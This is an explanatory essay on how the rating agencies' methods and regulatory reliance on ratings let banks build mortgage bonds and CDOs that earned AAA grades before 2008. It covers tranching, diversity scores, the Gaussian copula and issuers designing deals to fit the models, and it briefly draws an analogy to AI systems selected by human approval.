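# Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis: how products built to pass an evaluator caused systemic harm, and what that shows about AI

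## Credit ratings and mortgage bonds before 2002

A credit rating is a letter grade for an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Three firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue most of the world's ratings. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave their top grade, AAA, to a very large volume of bonds backed by American home loans, including many loans to people with poor credit records. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) cites a 2007 Fitch estimate that about 60 percent of structured products worldwide (securities that banks build out of pools of other debts) were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate issues. When homeowners began to default, the agencies downgraded many of the mortgage bonds, and banks that had treated them as nearly riskless lost money.

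No single lender, bank or agency planned this. The sellers built bonds to meet the agencies' standards, and they succeeded. The episode is a well-documented case of products shaped to pass an evaluator. It is relevant to AI because developers also train and select their systems partly by whether human judges approve of the output.

### What the grade measures

The S&P and Fitch scales run from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB and B down to D. Counting pluses and minuses, they have 22 steps, or notches (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010, *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*). Moody's scale has 21, from Aaa to C. The most important dividing line is between "investment grade" bonds, rated BBB- or higher, and "speculative grade", or junk, bonds, rated BB+ or lower.

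The notches above that line have very similar default rates. In the historical data Fitch used for its own models, annual default rates run from 0.02 to 0.75 percent across the ten investment-grade notches, and from 1.07 to 29.96 percent across the speculative ones. Neighbouring investment grades therefore differ, on average, by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Coval and his co-authors remark on how much precision it takes to tell such grades apart.

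The agencies also measure different things. S&P grades the probability of default, while Moody's and Fitch grade something closer to expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the money that investors lose in a default. If two bonds each have a 2 percent chance of default, but the first would then pay back 90 cents on the dollar and the second only 10, they are equally risky on S&P's measure. On Moody's, the first has an expected loss of 0.2 percent and the second 1.8 percent. A bond that seldom defaults but loses nearly everything when it does will therefore tend to get a better rating from S&P than from Moody's, and a seller who knows this can take it into account.

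Officially, a rating only ranks bonds by how safe they are relative to one another. But the agencies also promised that a given rating meant the same thing wherever it appeared. S&P described its ratings in 2007 as "a uniform measure of credit quality globally and across all types of debt instruments". Investors could reasonably apply what they had learned over decades about AAA companies to AAA mortgage bonds. Coval and his co-authors call this comparability an illusion that issuers created by having the new products rated on the existing scale.

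### How an opinion became a permission

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, mostly for railroad bonds, and sold them to investors in manuals. Poor's followed in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924, according to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*. No regulator relied on the ratings yet, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that Moody's first volume changed bond yields and reduced the gap in knowledge between better and worse informed investors. This suggests that ratings could matter without legal backing.

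In February 1936, the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of national banks, prohibited banks from buying bonds whose characteristics were "distinctly or predominantly speculative". A footnote added that banks could find these terms in "recognized rating manuals" and that a doubtful bond needed the support of at least two manuals. The Mercatus history concludes that regulators had in effect given private judgments the force of law.

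The correspondence of the time shows a looser rule. Morrill (1936), secretary of the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, circulated it to the Fed's regional agents in *Interpretation of Comptroller's Regulation re Investment Securities*. The head of the New York Fed reported that banks were unsure whether a rating settled if a bond qualified, and whether three grades qualified or four. The Comptroller, J. F. T. O'Connor, declined to name a grade. He replied that if he did, bank officers might assume they had done their duty once a bond fell into the right class, and the rating service's judgment would replace their own. He meant the rating manuals as an aid, chiefly for banks that lacked the means to investigate a borrower, and a bond with no rating could still qualify.

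Supervisors kept up this position for decades, at least on paper. In 1938 they agreed on how examiners should use the manuals, with the dividing line below the four highest grades. Randall (1968), then chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, still described ratings as one indicator among others and said that appraising a bank's assets was solely the examiner's job. But even if examiners are free to disagree with a manual, a banker who wants no trouble with them will still buy bonds rated BBB or better.

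Until around 1970, the agencies made their money by selling manuals to investors. They then switched to charging the issuer, the seller of the bond, under a model now called issuer-pays. The change began in 1968 and came in steps. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) dates the switch for corporate bonds to 1970 at Moody's and July 1974 at S&P. A common explanation is that photocopiers made the manuals hard to sell, because customers could copy them. The new income paid for a much larger staff. Moody's never employed more than four people between 1920 and 1935, but by 1995 it had 560 analysts and S&P had 800, according to figures that *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), an archival history of the 1975 rule, takes from earlier scholarship. The switch also created a conflict of interest, since the issuer now chose and paid the agency and could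 take its business elsewhere.

The second rule concerned broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to hold capital against a fall in the value of what they own, using discounts called "haircuts". A firm that owns a $1 million bond with a 10 percent haircut may count only $900,000 of it toward its capital. Over a hundred broker-dealers had disappeared as independent firms in the late 1960s, some with customers' money at risk, and at the end of 1972 the SEC published a draft of a tougher net capital rule.

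That draft did not mention ratings. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* uses the SEC's files to show that the idea of including them came from outside the agency. Of 151 letters commenting on the draft, thirteen discussed the rating agencies, and nine of those asked the SEC to make their ratings mandatory, as the New York Stock Exchange already did for its members. Some SEC staff objected. Marc Berman, an official in the division that wrote the rule, preferred to rely on market prices. The SEC had also just investigated Penn Central, a railroad that went bankrupt in 1970. A division of Moody's had rated the railroad's short-term debt "prime" until three weeks before the bankruptcy, although people there had known for months that the company might fail. As late as September 1973, a senior SEC official said the staff were "still not certain" about using ratings.

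Two months later, the revised draft called for a rating from one "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO), and the final rule of June 1975 called for two. The SEC did not explain why it added the second, but the archival history suggests that it may have been a guard against inflated ratings. The SEC did not say which firms were NRSROs until March 1976, when it named Moody's, S&P and Fitch in a letter to Lehman Brothers. According to the SEC's 1997 summary, a firm could take a smaller haircut on commercial paper (short-term corporate debt) if two NRSROs placed it in their top three categories, and on bonds if two placed them in their top four. The SEC (2014) later noted that securities outside the rule's listed classes generally took a haircut of 15 or 40 percent, and securities with no ready market took 100 percent.

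Historians disagree about how much the NRSRO label mattered. Richard Sylla regards it as a minor detail in a business that grew because it was useful. Frank Partnoy argues that it was a licence that shut out competitors and let the agencies' ratings get worse without the agencies losing customers. Partnoy is more convincing on competition, since the SEC admitted only four more firms over the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the field to the original three by the end of 2000. State, federal and foreign rules also adopted the label, including rules for insurers. In *References to Ratings of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2008), the SEC asked whether its own rules had put an "official seal of approval" on ratings and weakened investors' own analysis.

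S&P began charging corporate issuers in July 1974, and the SEC finished its rule eleven months later. From then on, an issuer that paid for a rating got an opinion for investors and, if the grade was high enough, a lower capital charge for the brokers who held the bond.

### Pools, tranches and subordination

Home loans entered this system through securitization. A lender sells loans to a trust, which pays for them by issuing bonds called residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS). The homeowners' monthly payments go to the bondholders. Three government-backed bodies, Ginnie Mae, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, guarantee the RMBS in their own programmes against credit losses. Other RMBS, called "non-agency", have no such guarantee, so investors lose money when a foreclosure sale brings in less than the homeowner owed. Subprime and Alt-A loans went into non-agency deals. Subprime loans were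 made to borrowers with weak credit, while Alt-A loans fell between subprime and prime and often had little paperwork.

The trust divides its bonds into ranked layers, or tranches, so that some can be safer, and rated higher, than the average loan in the pool. Losses hit the most junior tranche first and reach each higher one only when the one below is exhausted. The bottom layer is the equity tranche, which the trust usually creates by holding more in loans than it issues in bonds. The middle layers, usually rated BBB or A, are the mezzanine. The senior tranche takes losses last and pays the lowest yield. The trust has a further cushion in "excess spread", the interest homeowners pay minus the fees and bond interest the trust owes.

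The share of the pool that ranks below a given grade is its subordination. Ashcraft and his co-authors calculate it for any grade *i* as:

Subordination below *i* = 1 − (face value of securities rated *i* or higher ÷ face value of all the mortgages in the pool)

Suppose a trust holds $1 billion of mortgages and an agency rates the top $850 million of bonds AAA. The remaining $150 million, or 15 percent of the pool, is the subordination below AAA. Leaving excess spread aside, the pool would have to lose that $150 million before AAA investors lost anything. For the same loans, a stricter agency requires more subordination, so the percentage is a convenient gauge of rating standards. Sellers want it to be low because AAA bonds pay the lowest interest, and every extra dollar of them makes the deal cheaper to fund. In a typical subprime or Alt-A deal before the crisis, 80 to 95 percent of the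 bonds were AAA.

Coval and his co-authors use a toy example to show how a pool of risky loans can yield mostly safe bonds. Two bonds each pay $1 with 90 percent probability and nothing with 10 percent, and they default independently. An issuer pools them and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. The senior claim fails only if both default, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. With three such bonds and three claims, the senior claim fails 0.1 percent of the time, the middle claim 2.8 percent and the junior claim 27.1 percent, so two of the three claims are safer than any of the underlying bonds.

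The total risk is unchanged. The three failure rates add up to 30 percent, the same as for three separate bonds at 10 percent each. Tranching concentrates the risk at the bottom, which works only if the bonds do not fail together. If the two bonds in the first example always defaulted at the same time, the senior claim would again have a 10 percent chance of failing. Much of what the agencies' models later had to estimate was where real mortgages lay between independent and simultaneous default.

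Tranching can be repeated. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a tranched pool of debts, and the debts can themselves be tranches. Suppose a bank pools two junior claims, each from a separate two-bond pool and each with a 19 percent chance of failing, and issues two new claims against the pair. If defaults are still independent, the new senior claim fails with probability 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6 percent, so half of the riskiest material is now safer than the original bonds. An ABS CDO does this with tranches of other securitizations, often mezzanine RMBS. These CDOs gave banks a use for the BBB tranches.

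### The 2001 capital rule

A bank must hold capital, money its owners stand to lose, equal to 8 percent of its assets after weighting each asset for risk. In November 2001, the four federal banking regulators issued a final rule, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines* (2001), that based the weights for securitization tranches on their credit ratings. The rule took effect on 1 January 2002.

| Grade of the tranche | Risk weight | Capital for $100 million held |
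|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB | 100% | $8 million |
| BB | 200% | $16 million |

A rating below BB no longer helped the bank, which faced stricter capital requirements of up to a dollar for each dollar of the position.

Qualifying home loans that a bank kept on its own books carried a 50 percent weight, so $100 million of them required $4 million of capital. A bank that held $100 million of AAA bonds made from similar loans needed $1.6 million. The Mercatus history gives the same two percentages but applies the higher one to "lower-rated mortgage securities" in general. This understates how steeply the requirement rose as ratings fell, since a BBB tranche required twice as much capital as the loans did and a BB tranche four times as much. The regulators' purpose was sensible, because a senior tranche is safer than the whole pool if its rating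 is right, but the rules also gave banks a financial reason to prefer higher ratings.

Several commenters on the proposal objected that the agencies did not design ratings for setting bank capital, and that an agency could hardly be objective about a deal when the bank behind it was paying for the rating. The regulators answered that investors relied on ratings, and that this reliance disciplined the agencies and so gave regulators confidence too. This argument is close to circular, since some of those investors relied on ratings because regulators had told them to. In 2008 the SEC asked whether such rules had weakened the scrutiny that the bank regulators were counting on.

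The critics won one change to the proposal, which would have let a bank use the highest rating on a traded tranche. They warned that this would encourage rating shopping, in which an issuer collects several opinions and publishes the best, and the final rule made banks use the lowest rating instead. But the rule still required only one rating for a traded tranche, and it could not account for unfavourable opinions that issuers had received privately and never published.

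### Selection without a plan

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once people are rewarded for meeting it, even if no one cheats. Blind selection is a process that keeps whatever passes a test, without anyone intending to deceive the tester. A bank might run twenty mixes of loans through an agency's model and sell the one that earns the largest AAA share for the least money. Even if every figure it submits is true, the winning mix is likely to be one the model rated too generously, because a mix it rated too harshly would have lost. If this happens over thousands of deals, the market fills with bonds that are worse than their grades, though each banker can truthfully say that the bond met the standard.

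However, if issuer-pays and the regulatory use of ratings were enough to cause this, it should have started much earlier, because issuers had been paying since the early 1970s. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) point out that bias in ratings "only recently emerged as a concern" and find it hard to believe that investors needed thirty years to notice it.

Some evidence suggests that charging issuers raised ratings from the beginning. Jiang and his co-authors compared Moody's and S&P's grades on the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged too, its grades rose to Moody's level, but only on bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better grade. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered the yield by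 roughly 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year to the issuer in 1974.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favorable explanation for the same rise. It finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors, so the higher grades may have reflected better information. The comparison with Moody's shows that S&P's grades rose but cannot show which agency's grades were right. S&P raised grades only for its more lucrative or more eager customers, which looks like pressure to match a competitor's generosity, although eager customers also had the most reason to share their financial records with an analyst.

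On either reading the effect was small, a fifth of a rating category, which is too little to turn a junk bond into a AAA one. Skreta and Veldkamp therefore ask whether a change in the credit market magnified an effect that had been slight or absent before. They look first at the products the agencies were rating. Two agencies will nearly always agree about a simple bond, so a seller gains little by choosing between them. CDOs were complex, and annual issues of them grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006.

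## How the agencies' models turned risky loans into AAA bonds, 2000 to 2005

CDOs are complex largely because grading a senior tranche requires estimating how likely every possible level of loss on the pool is. An analyst grading a company's bond can ignore whether other companies will fail in the same year. As Coval and colleagues point out, this made tranches harder to grade than the single companies on which the agencies had built their expertise. The agencies used statistical models in two rounds. One team graded RMBS from data on the mortgages, and another graded ABS CDOs from the grades on the RMBS.

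### Grading a pool of mortgages

To rate an RMBS, an agency started with a file on the loans in the pool. Its model estimated each loan's chance of default from facts such as the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house and the quality of the paperwork. It then estimated how much of the loan the lender would lose after foreclosing and selling the house. Multiplying the two estimates for each loan and adding up the results gave the pool's expected loss. This was an average, and a AAA bond had to survive much worse conditions, so the agency also estimated losses under harsher scenarios, using the harshest for the highest grades. The subordination it required below each grade was the pool's loss in that grade's scenario, minus whatever the excess spread would cover.

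House prices affect this calculation in two ways. Suppose a family borrows $200,000 against a house worth $250,000, and a forced sale costs the lender a fifth of the house's value in fees and discounts. If prices hold steady, the lender gets its $200,000 back. If prices fall by 20 percent, the sale brings in $160,000, and the lender loses a fifth of the loan. The fall also makes default more likely, because a family that runs out of money can no longer clear the debt by selling the house.

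The required subordination therefore depends heavily on how severe a housing downturn the agency assumes in its AAA scenario. If 30 percent of the loans default in that scenario and each loses half its balance, the pool loses 15 percent, and the bank can sell $850 million of AAA bonds on $1 billion of mortgages. If the agency instead assumes that 20 percent default and each loses 40 percent, the pool loses 8 percent, and the bank can sell $920 million from the same mortgages.

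Fitch's subprime model assumed that house prices would keep rising, according to a 2007 speech by Robert Rodriguez, the head of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, which Coval and colleagues quote. On a conference call that March, Fitch told Rodriguez's colleague that the model's main drivers were credit scores and house prices that rose by a low or middle single-digit percentage a year, as they had for 50 years. Fitch said that if prices stayed flat for a long time, the model "would start to break down". If they fell by 1 or 2 percent a year, it would break down completely, and the losses might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

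That account is a critic's record of a phone call, but a former Moody's insider described the same weakness. Gary Witt joined the Moody's group that rated CDOs in 2000 and helped run it from March 2004 to September 2005. In *Statement of Gary Witt* (Witt, 2010), his testimony to the federal commission that investigated the crisis, he said that Moody's built its RMBS and CDO models on fairly recent data. The country had not had a large nationwide fall in house prices since the Great Depression, which people regarded as a remote exception. The models therefore had no such fall to learn from, and nobody at Moody's had to decide that one was impossible. Earlier versions of the models had the same gap. In his view the standards of the CDO models did not slip, but the loans got worse and the models did not detect the change.

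Many RMBS paid their investors a floating rate, so a rise in short-term rates could also shrink the excess spread that protected them. Witt recalled that S&P kept its old interest-rate assumptions after rates began to rise in 2004, and that its ratings on mezzanine RMBS were therefore higher than Moody's until it updated those assumptions in mid-2005. He did not work on RMBS and was relying on press reports and market contacts.

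### Grading a CDO made of RMBS

An analyst who rated an ABS CDO worked from the bonds in its pool rather than the underlying mortgages. *Moody's Approach to Rating Multisector CDOs* (Gluck and Remeza, 2000) set out the procedure that Moody's used, with small changes, until mid-2005. It needed three inputs: how likely each bond was to default, how much a defaulted bond would pay back, and how correlated the defaults would be.

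The default probability came from the grade the bond already had. Very few structured bonds had ever defaulted, so Moody's had no useful record to consult. But it aimed to give each grade to bonds with a certain expected loss, so it could work backward:

Assumed default probability = expected loss implied by the grade ÷ (1 − recovery rate)

If a grade implied an expected loss of 2 percent, and a defaulted bond would pay back 60 percent, the default probability had to be 5 percent. This calculation assumed that the RMBS team had graded the bond correctly. If that team had underestimated the risk of falling house prices, the default probability was too low, but the CDO calculation used it as if it were a measured default rate.

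The recovery rates had a somewhat firmer basis. Moody's took a large sample of structured deals and ran many cash-flow scenarios through them to estimate how much each tranche would lose if it lost anything. It assumed higher recoveries for larger or higher-rated tranches and tried to err on the low side.

For the third input, Moody's used a number called the diversity score. The idea was to replace a large pool of bonds that tend to default together with a smaller, imaginary pool of identical bonds that default independently, chosen so that both have a similar spread of losses. The diversity score, *D*, is the number of bonds in the imaginary pool. Because those bonds are independent, the chance that exactly *k* of them default is given by the binomial distribution, the one that gives the odds of *k* heads in *D* tosses of a biased coin:

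P(k defaults) = [D! ÷ (k! × (D − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(D − k)

Witt illustrated this with $100 million of BBB bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of default, backing a senior claim of $70 million. He assumed for simplicity that a bond in default pays nothing, so the senior claim takes losses once losses on the bonds pass $30 million. He calculated the results for scores of 10 and 20. The row for a score of 7 is an additional calculation using his method.

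| Diversity score | Size of each imaginary bond | Defaults needed to hurt the senior claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $5 million | 7 or more | 0.003% |
| 10 | $10 million | 4 or more | 0.1% |
| 7 | $14.3 million | 3 or more | 0.4% |

He put the senior claim at clearly Aaa with a score of 20 and at about Aa2, Moody's version of AA, with a score of 10. The rows describe the same pool of bonds, differing only in how independent the analyst thinks the bonds are, yet the risk of the senior claim varies by a factor of more than a hundred.

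The last step was to cut the distribution of losses into grades. Moody's analysts calculated the expected loss of each tranche about a hundred times, under different interest rates, timings of default and speeds of early repayment, and converted the results into a grade by fixed guidelines. S&P used what it called a scenario default rate, which Luo, Tang and Wang (2009), in *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*, explain. For a AAA tranche, S&P looked for the level of defaults that the pool was no more likely to exceed than a AAA corporate bond was to default. If the tranche could survive that level, it qualified. (The agencies could still depart from the result, and Griffin and Tang examine one agency's adjustments beyond its model.)

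### Where the correlation figures came from

Moody's calculated the diversity score from default correlations, one for each pair of bonds. For *n* identical bonds, matching the spread of losses in the real and imaginary pools gives:

D = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × default correlation)

*D* cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, however many bonds the pool holds. Witt recalled that in 2004 and 2005 Moody's set the correlation at 14 percent for two investment-grade bonds from the same part of the mortgage market. A hundred subprime RMBS therefore counted as about seven independent bonds.

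The assumed correlation between a prime RMBS and a subprime one was only 3 percent. If half of the hundred bonds are prime, the formula gives a diversity score of nearly 11 instead of 7, a large increase for mixing two kinds of home loan that a national fall in house prices would hit together.

Moody's based these correlations on judgment. Gluck and Remeza wrote that there was no meaningful record of defaults from which to calculate them, so Moody's had set them after long discussions with its specialists in each kind of security and with "a considerable degree of common sense". They called the result "more or less a theoretical view". Witt later called the figures educated guesses.

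Moody's attached safeguards to these guesses. It was comfortable with its correlations only if no single state accounted for more than about 20 percent of the underlying loans, with a somewhat higher limit for California, New York and Texas. It assumed very high correlations between bonds that the same issuer had sold in the same year. It also raised its assumed default rates to allow for the state of the economy, so, as Gluck and Remeza explained, a correlation of zero between two sectors did not mean that Moody's thought a recession would spare one of them. This defence was reasonable in 2000, when a typical ABS CDO held about one-third RMBS, with the rest spread over commercial mortgages, credit cards, aircraft leases and many other assets.

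Aircraft leases, mutual fund fees and loans on manufactured homes suffered heavy losses after 2001, so investors in ABS CDOs concentrated on ordinary mortgages. The average diversity score of the mezzanine ABS CDOs that Moody's rated fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004. RMBS came to make up 75 and even 85 percent of some pools, according to *Moody's revises CDO correlation*, an article in the trade publication Asset Securitization Report. The ratings of these CDOs now depended mainly on the correlation between one RMBS and another, which had previously been one guess among dozens.

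Moody's revised the figures in June 2005, this time using data from at least 1,000 rating actions in each major sector, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Moody's implementing changes to its asset correlation framework*. This was better than relying on common sense, but a rating action is an agency's own decision to raise or lower a grade. The new correlations therefore measured how often Moody's had changed its ratings of several bonds at once, over a period with no national housing slump. Fu, speaking for Moody's, admitted that correlations were "quite elusive" because the market had no agreed way to derive them. Fitch had warned the month before against relying only on past defaults or ratings.

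Witt accepts with hindsight that both sets of correlations should have been higher, but he thinks much higher ones would have been hard to justify at the time. The historical data did not support them, and the extra yield that investors demanded on AAA tranches of mezzanine ABS CDOs had halved since 2003. The fall in yield is a weak reason, because many of those investors were relying on the ratings.

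His other explanation was a lack of staff and money. The number of deals was growing by 50 percent a year, and his group of about 80 analysts had no research staff. Investment banks kept hiring away its best people. When he found an experienced quantitative analyst who wanted to join, his boss refused to pay an extra $20,000, and an insurance company hired the man. He left the CDO group in September 2005. He testified that he did not think Moody's was getting the ratings wrong, but that he thought it was spending far too little to make sure they were accurate.

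### The Gaussian copula

The growing concentration also exposed a flaw in the binomial method. The method used independent imaginary bonds to represent the real ones, and as the real bonds became more closely linked, it used fewer imaginary bonds and the two pools became less alike. Moody's (2005) explained that concentrated pools have "fat-tailed" losses, meaning that many bonds default together more often. Witt, who co-wrote that methodology paper, had proposed a version of the binomial that allowed for correlation directly. His superiors preferred the Gaussian copula, which S&P, Fitch and the investment banks were already adopting, and it became Moody's standard for ABS CDOs in June 2005.

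The copula is a way to simulate bonds that default together. In its simplest form, each bond gets a score, *X*, with a shared part and a private part:

X = sqrt(r) × M + sqrt(1 − r) × Z

*M* is a random number that all the bonds share, representing the state of the economy. *Z* is a separate random number for each bond. Both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The asset correlation, *r*, sets how much each bond's outcome depends on *M* rather than *Z*. When *r* is 0 the bonds are independent, and when it is 1 they all default or survive together.

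A bond defaults if its score falls below a cut-off. For a bond with default probability *p*, the cut-off is Ninv(*p*), the point below which a normal variable falls with probability *p*. (N is the normal distribution function and Ninv is its inverse.) Each bond therefore defaults with probability *p* whatever the correlation *r*, which affects only how much defaults cluster.

For a very large pool of identical bonds, no simulation is necessary. Once *M* is fixed, the bonds are independent of one another, and the share that defaults is N((Ninv(p) − sqrt(r) × M) ÷ sqrt(1 − r)). This share rises as *M* falls. The chance that more than a share *x* of the pool defaults is therefore the chance that *M* is low enough to cause it, which works out as:

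P(default rate above x) = N((Ninv(p) − sqrt(1 − r) × Ninv(x)) ÷ sqrt(r))

In this example, a senior tranche loses money once more than 24 percent of the bonds default. The probabilities below are calculated from the formula, and no agency published them.

| | r = 0.10 | r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 5% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| p = 10% | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Doubling the correlation makes the tranche about eleven times as likely to fail, and doubling the default probability as well makes it about seventy times as likely. If these are ten-year probabilities, they can be compared with those Fitch used for corporate bonds, which were 0.19 percent for AAA, 1.15 percent for AA- and 7.26 percent for BBB-. On that scale, the tranche falls from AAA to about AA- with the first change and to the edge of junk with both. An analyst could not have determined from the data of the early 2000s whether the correlation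 *r* was 0.10 or 0.20.

Under the formula, a lower correlation also let an issuer sell more of the pool as AAA. With a default probability of 5 percent and an *r* of 0.10, the pool has a 0.19 percent chance of a default rate above 22 percent, so the AAA tranche has to withstand 22 percent of the bonds defaulting. With an *r* of 0.20, it has to withstand 35 percent. If half the money is recovered on each default, raising *r* from 0.10 to 0.20 increases the subordination needed below AAA from 11 percent of the pool to about 17 percent.

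Even an honest analyst who was unsure of the default probability would understate a tranche's risk by using the average of the plausible values. Suppose 5 and 10 percent seem equally likely and *r* is 0.10. Putting the average, 7.5 percent, into the formula gives a 0.7 percent risk of failure. But the risk is 0.1 percent if the default probability is 5 percent and 2.7 percent if it is 10 percent, so the tranche has about a 1.4 percent chance of failing. Coval and colleagues recommend that agencies build this uncertainty into their models and accept that they would then rate far fewer bonds AAA.

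Witt objected to the copula at the time because the normal distribution has thin tails, meaning it gives little weight to extreme events such as many bonds failing at once. He also worried that errors in a simulation are hard to catch. Moody's acknowledged in May 2008 that a bug in one of its models had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of structured products.

Witt compared the two methods on a sample mezzanine pool and found the older binomial method more generous at the AAA level. With 23 percent subordination, the binomial method, stress included, gave an expected loss of 0.0037 percent, while the copula gave 0.0067 percent. The switch to the copula therefore may not have loosened the ratings, although some press accounts of the crisis suggested it did. Witt was defending his own work, but he also conceded that the copula may have lowered Moody's standards for CDOs made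 of higher-rated bonds, which were a minority.

Luo and colleagues tried to measure how much a better model would have helped. They regraded 279 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2004 with a model that adds a common cause of default that the usual economic indicators miss. The amount of AAA bonds shrank by 12 percent on average. Among the ABS CDOs that the model marked as high-risk, about 80 percent of the AAA tranches were later downgraded, compared with none in the low-risk group. A better model could therefore tell worse deals from better ones, but the 12 percent cut was modest, and any CDO model still starts from default probabilities based on the RMBS grades.

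### What a second round does to an error

Coval and colleagues ran a simulation to test how much a small mistake in those probabilities matters. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, about the risk of a BB+ bond, and paid back half its face value if it did. They set the correlation at 0.20 within each pool and at zero between pools. Each pool had three tranches. The junior tranche took the first 6 percent of losses, the mezzanine tranche took the next 6 percent, and the senior tranche, the remaining 88 percent of the pool, took only losses above 12 percent. The senior tranche received a AAA rating and the mezzanine a BBB-.

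They then built the equivalent of an ABS CDO by pooling the 40 mezzanine tranches and cutting the new pool at the same points, 6 and 12 percent. The new mezzanine and senior claims both earned a AAA, so 94 percent of a pool made entirely of BBB- tranches now had the top rating. Finally, they changed one assumption at a time and rated everything again.

| Claim | Baseline | Correlation 0.40 | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% |
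|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round mezzanine | BBB- | BB- | B+ | CCC |
| First-round senior | AAA | A+ | AAA | A+ |
| Second-round mezzanine | AAA | B+ | BBB- | Below the scale |
| Second-round senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

When the default probability rises from 5 to 7.5 percent, the original bonds fall only from BB+ to BB-. The second-round mezzanine claim falls nine notches, from AAA to BBB-, the lowest grade above junk. At a default probability of 10 percent, it loses half its expected payoff. An error in the estimated default probability that would hardly matter to an owner of the original bonds can therefore cause heavy losses for an investor who holds a AAA claim from the second round.

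The first-round senior tranche, by contrast, drops to A+ at a default probability of 10 percent, but its expected payoff falls by only 0.01 percent. This is partly because the investment grades are narrow. A single round of tranching with a decent cushion protected the senior investor's money fairly well, even when the grade was wrong.

These results aren't comparable with the figures from the formula above. In the simulation, the first-round mezzanine tranche fails 2.07 percent of the time. The formula, with a *p* of 5 percent and an *r* of 0.20, gives about 9 percent for the same tranche, so the simulation's 0.20 must represent a much weaker link between bonds than the formula's. The exact notches in the table therefore depend on a weak correlation. Assuming no correlation between pools also makes the second round look safer. Real mortgage pools overlapped in region and year of lending,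 so RMBS from different pools were likely to get into trouble at the same time.

### Two teams

If a second round magnifies errors in the first, the obvious precaution is to examine the mortgages behind the RMBS. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) explains why the agencies generally did not. MacKenzie, a sociologist, drew on documents and 87 interviews, most of them oral histories of people in these markets. He found that, at both banks and agencies, one group evaluated mortgage securities and another, with different habits, evaluated CDOs.

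The mortgage specialists had traditionally worried about prepayment, the risk that homeowners would repay early and leave investors to reinvest at lower rates. That focus came from the American mortgage system of the 1930s and outlasted the conditions that produced it. The CDO specialists worried about default and organised their work around correlation, which the mortgage specialists did not use explicitly.

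When ABS CDOs appeared, the CDO group at each of the three agencies took the grades that the mortgage group had already assigned and analysed the new structure as one more kind of CDO. MacKenzie calls the ABS CDO "a kind of epistemic orphan" because it was marginal to both groups' expertise. Moody's CDO analysts had consulted the mortgage specialists about correlations and asked about the mix of states in a pool, but by Witt's account, the published grade on each bond was still the most important input to a CDO rating.

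This division of labour suited the banks as well as the agencies. A bank could buy BBB RMBS at BBB yields, put them into a CDO and sell most of the CDO at the lower yields that AAA investors accepted. MacKenzie argues that the two-stage evaluation made this so profitable.

The banks also knew how the second stage worked. Moody's published its CDO method, and the inputs were public. Witt defends this openness, arguing that outsiders could catch mistakes and no issuer could get special treatment, but he acknowledges that issuers who know the method will build their deals to fit it. Fitch went further and put its CDO model on its website as a spreadsheet, so a banker could change the bonds in a pool and see the effect before asking for a rating.

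## Lenders and banks build to the rating, 2002 to 2007

### Adjusting the deal

An agency's first opinion on a deal was usually private. As Skreta and Veldkamp describe it, the bank proposed a structure and asked for a "shadow rating", which stayed between bank and agency unless the bank paid to publish it. If the rating was too low, the agency might tell the bank that a slightly larger share of safer assets would earn the one it wanted. The bank then changed the deal and sold only the new version, so investors were not buying a deal with a hidden low rating.

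Banks could run the rating models themselves, so they could design much of a deal to get the rating they wanted without asking the agencies. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) point out in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that any mistake in a rating model was compounded over the many CDOs that issuers structured with it. The deals also looked alike, with banks typically structuring 70 to 85 percent of the securities as AAA whatever assets were in the pool.

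Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of loans, and the rating agency's model estimates that the pool would lose 15 percent in the AAA scenario, so the bank can sell $850 million of AAA bonds. The bank swaps the worst $100 million of loans, with an estimated loss of 30 percent, for loans with an estimated loss of 12 percent. The pool's estimated loss falls by $18 million, and the bank can sell $18 million more AAA bonds. This is legitimate, and the new pool may be safer. But the bank also wants to pay as little as possible for the replacement loans. If two lenders offer loans with identical files, and one charges less because its borrowers often fall behind, the bank can sell just as many AAA bonds with the cheaper loans. The bank therefore has a reason to buy loans with weaknesses the model doesn't measure.

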